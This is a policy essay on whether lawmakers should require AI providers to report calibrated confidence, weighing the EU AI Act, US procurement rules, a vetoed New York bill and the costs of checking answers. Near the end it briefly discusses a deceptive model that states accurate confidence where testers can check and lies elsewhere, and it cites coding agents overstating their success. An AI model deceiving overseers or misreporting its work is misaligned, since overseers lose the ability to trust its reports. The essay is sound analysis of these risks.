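Most of the experiments with language models lasted a single session, typically 20 to 25 minutes for the medical questions. One session is long enough to compare two phrases or two displays, but not to find out what people do once the display is familiar. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, a November 2026 paper on warnings about health answers, lists the single exposure among its limitations. It also notes that participants reported how sure they were about when to rely on a model, which does not show whether they relied on it at the right times.

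Short experiments also contain far more errors than a good product would. When half the answers are wrong, people soon have reason to be careful. If only one answer in 50 is wrong, someone who checks 20 answers has a 67% chance of finding no errors, and may conclude that checking is a waste of time. But longer use also gives people a chance to learn what a figure means. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that their card players might have learned when to trust themselves if they had played more rounds. This learning requires feedback, which many users of language models never get, and a model update can make the lessons obsolete.

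Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. Their data cover more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the period, and patient mortality did not change.

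The falling rejection rate could mean that the radiologists learned to trust a good tool, or that they stopped checking it. If 15% of the flags were false alarms, at least half of the rejections would have been mistakes at a rejection rate of 30%. At 12%, the radiologists would have accepted at least a fifth of the false alarms. Researchers would need the correct diagnosis for each scan to tell which explanation is right. The study also concerns yes-or-no flags, so it offers only indirect evidence about confidence figures.

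The FDA advises testing whether users can find and apply displayed information. Such a test would catch a confusing screen, but it is usually a short experiment too. MASAI used a stronger method, randomly assigning real patients and then counting the cancers that appeared later. A company could similarly show confidence figures to a random half of its users for several months, then check a sample of both groups' decisions against what turned out to be true.

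## What a duty to report calibrated confidence would change

Companies that offer general-purpose models can currently choose whether to report a model's confidence to users. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, 2024) argues that developers should have to build uncertainty estimation into these models and give users the estimates, and it looks for support in the EU AI Act.

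### The proposal

A US lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing that cited cases that did not exist, and a Canadian airline had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova reason that a person can say "I don't know" and that users should be able to expect the same of a model.

They find a use for uncertainty estimates under each of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Providers should always treat wrong answers as a foreseeable risk, and a confidence threshold could flag answers likely to be wrong (Article 9). High uncertainty could point to gaps in the training data or to wrong labels (Article 10). The technical documentation could include calibration plots (Article 11), and logs could record the confidence of each output (Article 12). People overseeing a system could use confidence figures to find doubtful outputs (Articles 13 and 14).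 Confidence would also provide a counterpart to average accuracy for each answer (Article 15).

This shows that uncertainty estimates could help a provider comply, but not that the Act requires them. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova partly accept this, since they call the Act a framework law that needs technical standards and propose uncertainty estimation as one. The Act's articles that they rely on cover only high-risk systems, which excludes most chatbot conversations.

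Calibration alone would not achieve their ideal either, which is for wrong answers to get 0% confidence and right answers 100%. That requires perfect discrimination. Model A from the first section is calibrated, but it has no discrimination because it reports 80% confidence for every answer.

### The compute dilemma

The dilemma in the paper's title is a side effect of how the Act classifies models. Estimating uncertainty usually takes extra computation, so a developer just below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations could make its model safer by adding uncertainty estimation and then face the stricter duties for models with systemic risk. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova expect this to discourage developers from adding it, and ask whether the law should exclude such computation from the count.

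The answer depends on the method. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, count computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, in particular any that updates its parameters. They exclude purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations, and the training of auxiliary models. For many large language models with $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, they approximate the total as

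$$C \approx 6PD$$

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would use about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, 10% less than the threshold. With invented amounts of data, four ways of adding uncertainty estimation would have these effects:

| Method | Extra training computation | Total if all of it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five full-size models | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
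| Reinforcement learning on stated confidence, 32 billion tokens | about 2.6 × 10²² | 9.03 × 10²⁴ |
| Temperature scaling on 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens | about 2 × 10¹⁹ | 9.00 × 10²⁴ |
| Repeated sampling while the model is in use | None | 9.00 × 10²⁴ |

Only the ensemble crosses the threshold, and few developers would train a very large language model five times to get a confidence figure. The reinforcement learning would need about 40 times as much data to have the same effect. The guidelines allow a provider's estimate of its training computation to be off by 30%, a margin about a hundred times what the reinforcement learning adds here. Monte Carlo dropout, the other main method in the 2024 paper, runs its extra passes when the model answers, so it doesn't multiply the training computation.

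The dilemma almost disappears for methods that developers apply after training. An exemption would achieve little, and developers could abuse it by describing ordinary fine-tuning as calibration work. The threshold may also be becoming less meaningful. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

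A better objection is that estimating confidence can take much more computation. An ensemble of five models needs about five times as much for every answer, and dropout typically takes 10 to 50 passes. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova list the resulting energy use among the main limitations of their proposal. A duty that allowed lighter methods, such as token probabilities or a small trained estimator, would avoid most of this extra computation.

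### Related duties since 2025

No bill, standard or regulator's proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to go as far as the 2024 paper. The nearest official wording is a condition for selling language models to the US government. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) directs agencies to buy only models that are truthful and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The Office of Management and Budget's December memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to write this condition into new contracts. A May letter from the Department of Energy (2026) covers how that department applies it.

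To meet the condition, a vendor must at least supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, material for users and a way to report bad outputs. The condition requires no figure or calibration test. An agency may also request benchmark scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. These scores are the closest thing to a measurement, but the vendor runs the tests. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

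The wording also does not cover a common kind of error. It applies when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, whereas output confidence concerns how likely the model is to be wrong. The spelling of "DEEPSEEK" is not in doubt, yet the model that miscounted its Ds was wrong every time. A vendor could meet the condition with a model that hedges on disputed historical questions but is confidently wrong about settled ones.

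New York came close to requiring all generative AI systems to warn users that outputs may be inaccurate. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have made the systems' owners and operators display a clear notice, with a penalty of up to $1,000 for each user who did not get it. A service with a million users could have faced up to $1 billion in penalties. An earlier draft also required the warning to "consistently apprise the user", but legislators removed that phrase, according to JD Supra's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*.

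Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she called it "inflexible" and "one-size-fits-all" and objected that it could violate free-speech protections by covering artistic content not intended as fact. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had made a similar constitutional argument.

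A fixed notice contains even less information than Model A's constant 80%, since it gives no error rate. A duty to report confidence would be more useful but would face a stronger version of the same legal objection, because some outputs, such as poems, have no probability of being right. Lawmakers could limit the duty to factual claims, but someone would then have to decide which sentences in a mixed answer are factual.

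Other American bills have different aims. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Fryc, 2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced in 2026. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the provisions of such bills into transparency, age checks, harmful content, regulated professions, data protection and liability. The transparency rules it describes are about telling users that they are talking to a machine, not how often it is wrong.

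### Four ways to write the duty

A lawmaker who wanted to go further would have to choose what exactly to require. These four designs differ in who can check them and how a provider could get around them:

| Duty | Who could check it | How a provider could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the model's average calibration | A regulator or independent tester with unpublished questions | State the average accuracy with every answer |
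| Show a confidence figure with every answer | Someone who collects many answers and marks them, but not a single user | Pad answers with obvious claims |
| Decline to answer below a set confidence | A regulator that counts errors among the answers given | Inflate the confidence, or offset guesses with easy answers |
| Give developers a machine-readable score | Each developer, with labelled cases from its own product | Supply a score that barely varies |

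The simplest trick under the first design is to state the same confidence for every answer, which a tester can catch by changing the difficulty of the questions. If Model A still states 80% on a harder set where it is right 60% of the time, its calibration error is 0.20. A provider could respond with one constant for each subject, such as 90% for geography and 70% for law. If the model is right that often in each, its calibration is perfect within both subjects, but a lawyer still can't use the stated confidence to tell a good answer from a bad one. A rule would therefore also have to require a measure of discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, within each subject.

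Such testing would cover 200 groups of answers if it used twenty subjects with ten confidence levels each. At about 250 answers per group, a tester would have to mark 50,000 answers for every version of the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. But its evaluation unit had 36 people in late July 2026 and also has to deal with risks such as cyberattacks (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission would probably need outside testers, whose methods it expects to be inconsistent at first.

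Under the second design, the provider can choose what to count as a claim. Suppose a model's answer to a tax question contains one important claim, which is right 60% of the time, and 19 trivial ones that are always right, such as that the tax office collects taxes. The model reports 99% confidence in all 20. On average 98% of the claims are right, so the calibration error is only 0.01, even though the model's confidence in the important claim is 39 percentage points too high. To prevent this, testers would have to decide in advance which claims matter and score only those.

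The third design controls what the model does, so it works even if users ignore percentages. Because a regulator cannot easily see a model's true confidence, it would probably limit the share of answers that are wrong instead. Suppose the limit is 10%. If Model B, whose confidence figures distinguish likely right answers from likely wrong ones, gives only its 700 answers marked 95%, 5% of them are wrong. It could then add 77 of the answers marked 45%, more than half of them wrong, and stay just within the limit because the low error rate on the easy questions offsets the guesses.

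When a model outputs a machine-readable confidence score alongside its text, the work of checking that score shifts to the companies that build products on the model. A company that sorts insurance claims, for example, has labelled cases to check the score against and loses money if the score is bad. It can also correct poor calibration with its own data, so the provider's score mainly needs to separate right answers from wrong ones. If providers had to announce updates that change what the score means, the company would know when to measure again.

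This design would also fit most easily into the AI Act, because Article 53 already requires providers to inform companies that build on their models. Free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from that requirement, but anyone who runs such a model can read its token probabilities directly. The drawback is that people who use the provider's own chatbot would not see the score.

### What Model B's figures are worth

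The benefit of a good confidence figure depends on the cost of errors and the cost of checking. Suppose an undetected error costs €20, a check costs €2 and a check always finds the error. For 1,000 answers from Model A or Model B, 200 of which are wrong, the total cost is

$$\text{cost} = 2 \times \text{checks} + 20 \times \text{undetected errors}$$

An answer is worth checking whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. That applies to every answer from Model A, but with Model B it applies only to the 300 answers marked 45%.

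| What the user does | Checks | Undetected errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 200 | €4,000 |
| Checks everything | 1,000 | 0 | €2,000 |
| Follows Model B's figures | 300 | 35 | €1,300 |
| Checks only half of B's low-confidence answers | 150 | 117.5 on average | €2,650 |
| Follows B's figures, but accuracy in the high-confidence group has fallen to 85% | 300 | 105 | €2,700 |

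Using Model B's figures saves €700 compared with checking everything. A user who had been accepting every answer would gain more from learning that one in five is wrong, since that is reason enough to check them all, which saves €2,000. Publishing an accurate average could therefore help careless users a good deal, even though it gives no information about individual answers.

The additional saving is easily lost, as the last two rows show. If users check a share $f$ of the low-confidence answers, the cost is $4000 - 2700f$, so they have to check about 74% of them to do better than someone who checks everything. That is demanding, given the experiment in which people who saw confidence scores opened fewer links. In the last row, the users do everything right, but the data have changed and the 95% figure is out of date. Once accuracy in the high-confidence group falls below 90%, checking everything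 is better than following Model B's figures.

Model B's figures change the user's best decision only when an error costs between about €3.60 and €40. Above €40, even a 5% chance of an error justifies a €2 check, so the user should check every answer. Below about €3.60, checking isn't worthwhile even for the answers marked 45% confident.

Confidence figures may not be most valuable where mistakes are worst. If an error costs €1,000 and a check costs €2, skipping the check saves money only on answers that are right more than 99.8% of the time. To establish that accuracy with 95% confidence, testers would need about 1,500 independent answers reported at 99.8% or higher, with no errors.

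Mandatory abstention has a different cost because the person has to find the answer without help. If Model B declines its 300 doubtful questions and each takes €5 of work, the total is €2,200, which is more than the cost of checking all 1,000 answers. Abstention costs the same as checking the doubtful answers only if finding an answer costs the same as checking one. That may be true of naming a capital city, but not of writing a computer program.

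### Which risks the duty would reach

A duty to report confidence could reduce the harm from ordinary factual errors, such as an invented court case, if wrong answers get low confidence figures and someone acts on those figures. It could also reduce misplaced reliance, where people trust an answer because it is fluent. Both problems occur in everyday use, and testers can measure whether displaying confidence helps. Unfair treatment is harder to reduce this way, and Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova acknowledge that uncertainty estimates do not directly address bias.

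The duty might also help with agents that act on a user's behalf. Suppose an agent is about to delete files that look like duplicates. If a wrong deletion would cost €500 and asking the user takes €1 of their time, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.2%. Coding agents recently overestimated their success by 34 to 55 percentage points, so their estimates are far too inaccurate for this decision. For now, a rule that the agent always asks before deleting anything would be safer. Better confidence estimates could later remove some unnecessary questions, but a duty to report confidence would not by itself make an agent stop to ask.

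A duty to report calibrated confidence would do little to prevent deliberate misuse. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova suggest that if someone tricks a model into writing fake news, a low confidence figure would be evidence that the text may be false. But the person spreading it already knows that and can delete the figure. Calibrated confidence could even help someone who wants to build a weapon, by showing which of the model's instructions are reliable.

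A deceptive model, which misleads its overseers to pursue some other aim, could state accurate confidence on every question that testers can mark and lie about the rest. An estimate computed from the model's internal activity would be harder to fake than a percentage in its text, but it would estimate only whether an answer is right, not what the model is trying to achieve.

### For and against a mandate

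The best argument for a mandate is that providers have information that users lack and little commercial reason to share it. A provider can measure its model's confidence in ways that users who see only the finished text cannot. If one company marks a fifth of its answers as doubtful and its rival marks none, the rival may look better even if it makes more errors. A duty on all providers would remove the disadvantage of reporting doubt, and it need not cost much if they use methods applied after training.

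Opponents can reply that providers are already improving without a mandate. OpenAI's models, for example, guessed much less often after one release in 2026. Business customers can also demand a usable score in their contracts and change suppliers if they don't get one. This reply works better for large customers than for individuals, who cannot negotiate and have no graded answers they could use to compare providers. OpenAI's models also started guessing more often again with a later release.

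The best argument against a mandate is that the law would require a number whose meaning nobody can guarantee. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses, so a provider could pass every official test while its figures were wrong for the questions a particular person asks. People might then check less than before because the percentage looks official, as in the rows of the table where using the figures is worse than checking everything.

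Supporters can answer that hardly anyone checks every answer. If users would otherwise accept everything, Model B's figures are still useful even when they are out of date. With accuracy in the high-confidence group at 85%, following the figures costs €2,700, while accepting everything costs €5,400. Lawmakers could also limit the duty to tasks with a clear right answer and require providers to name the data on which they measured calibration, so that developers could repeat the test on their own cases. This narrower duty would be much easier to enforce, but it would give the least help to people who ask a chatbot about a tax return or a lump under the skin and have no test data.
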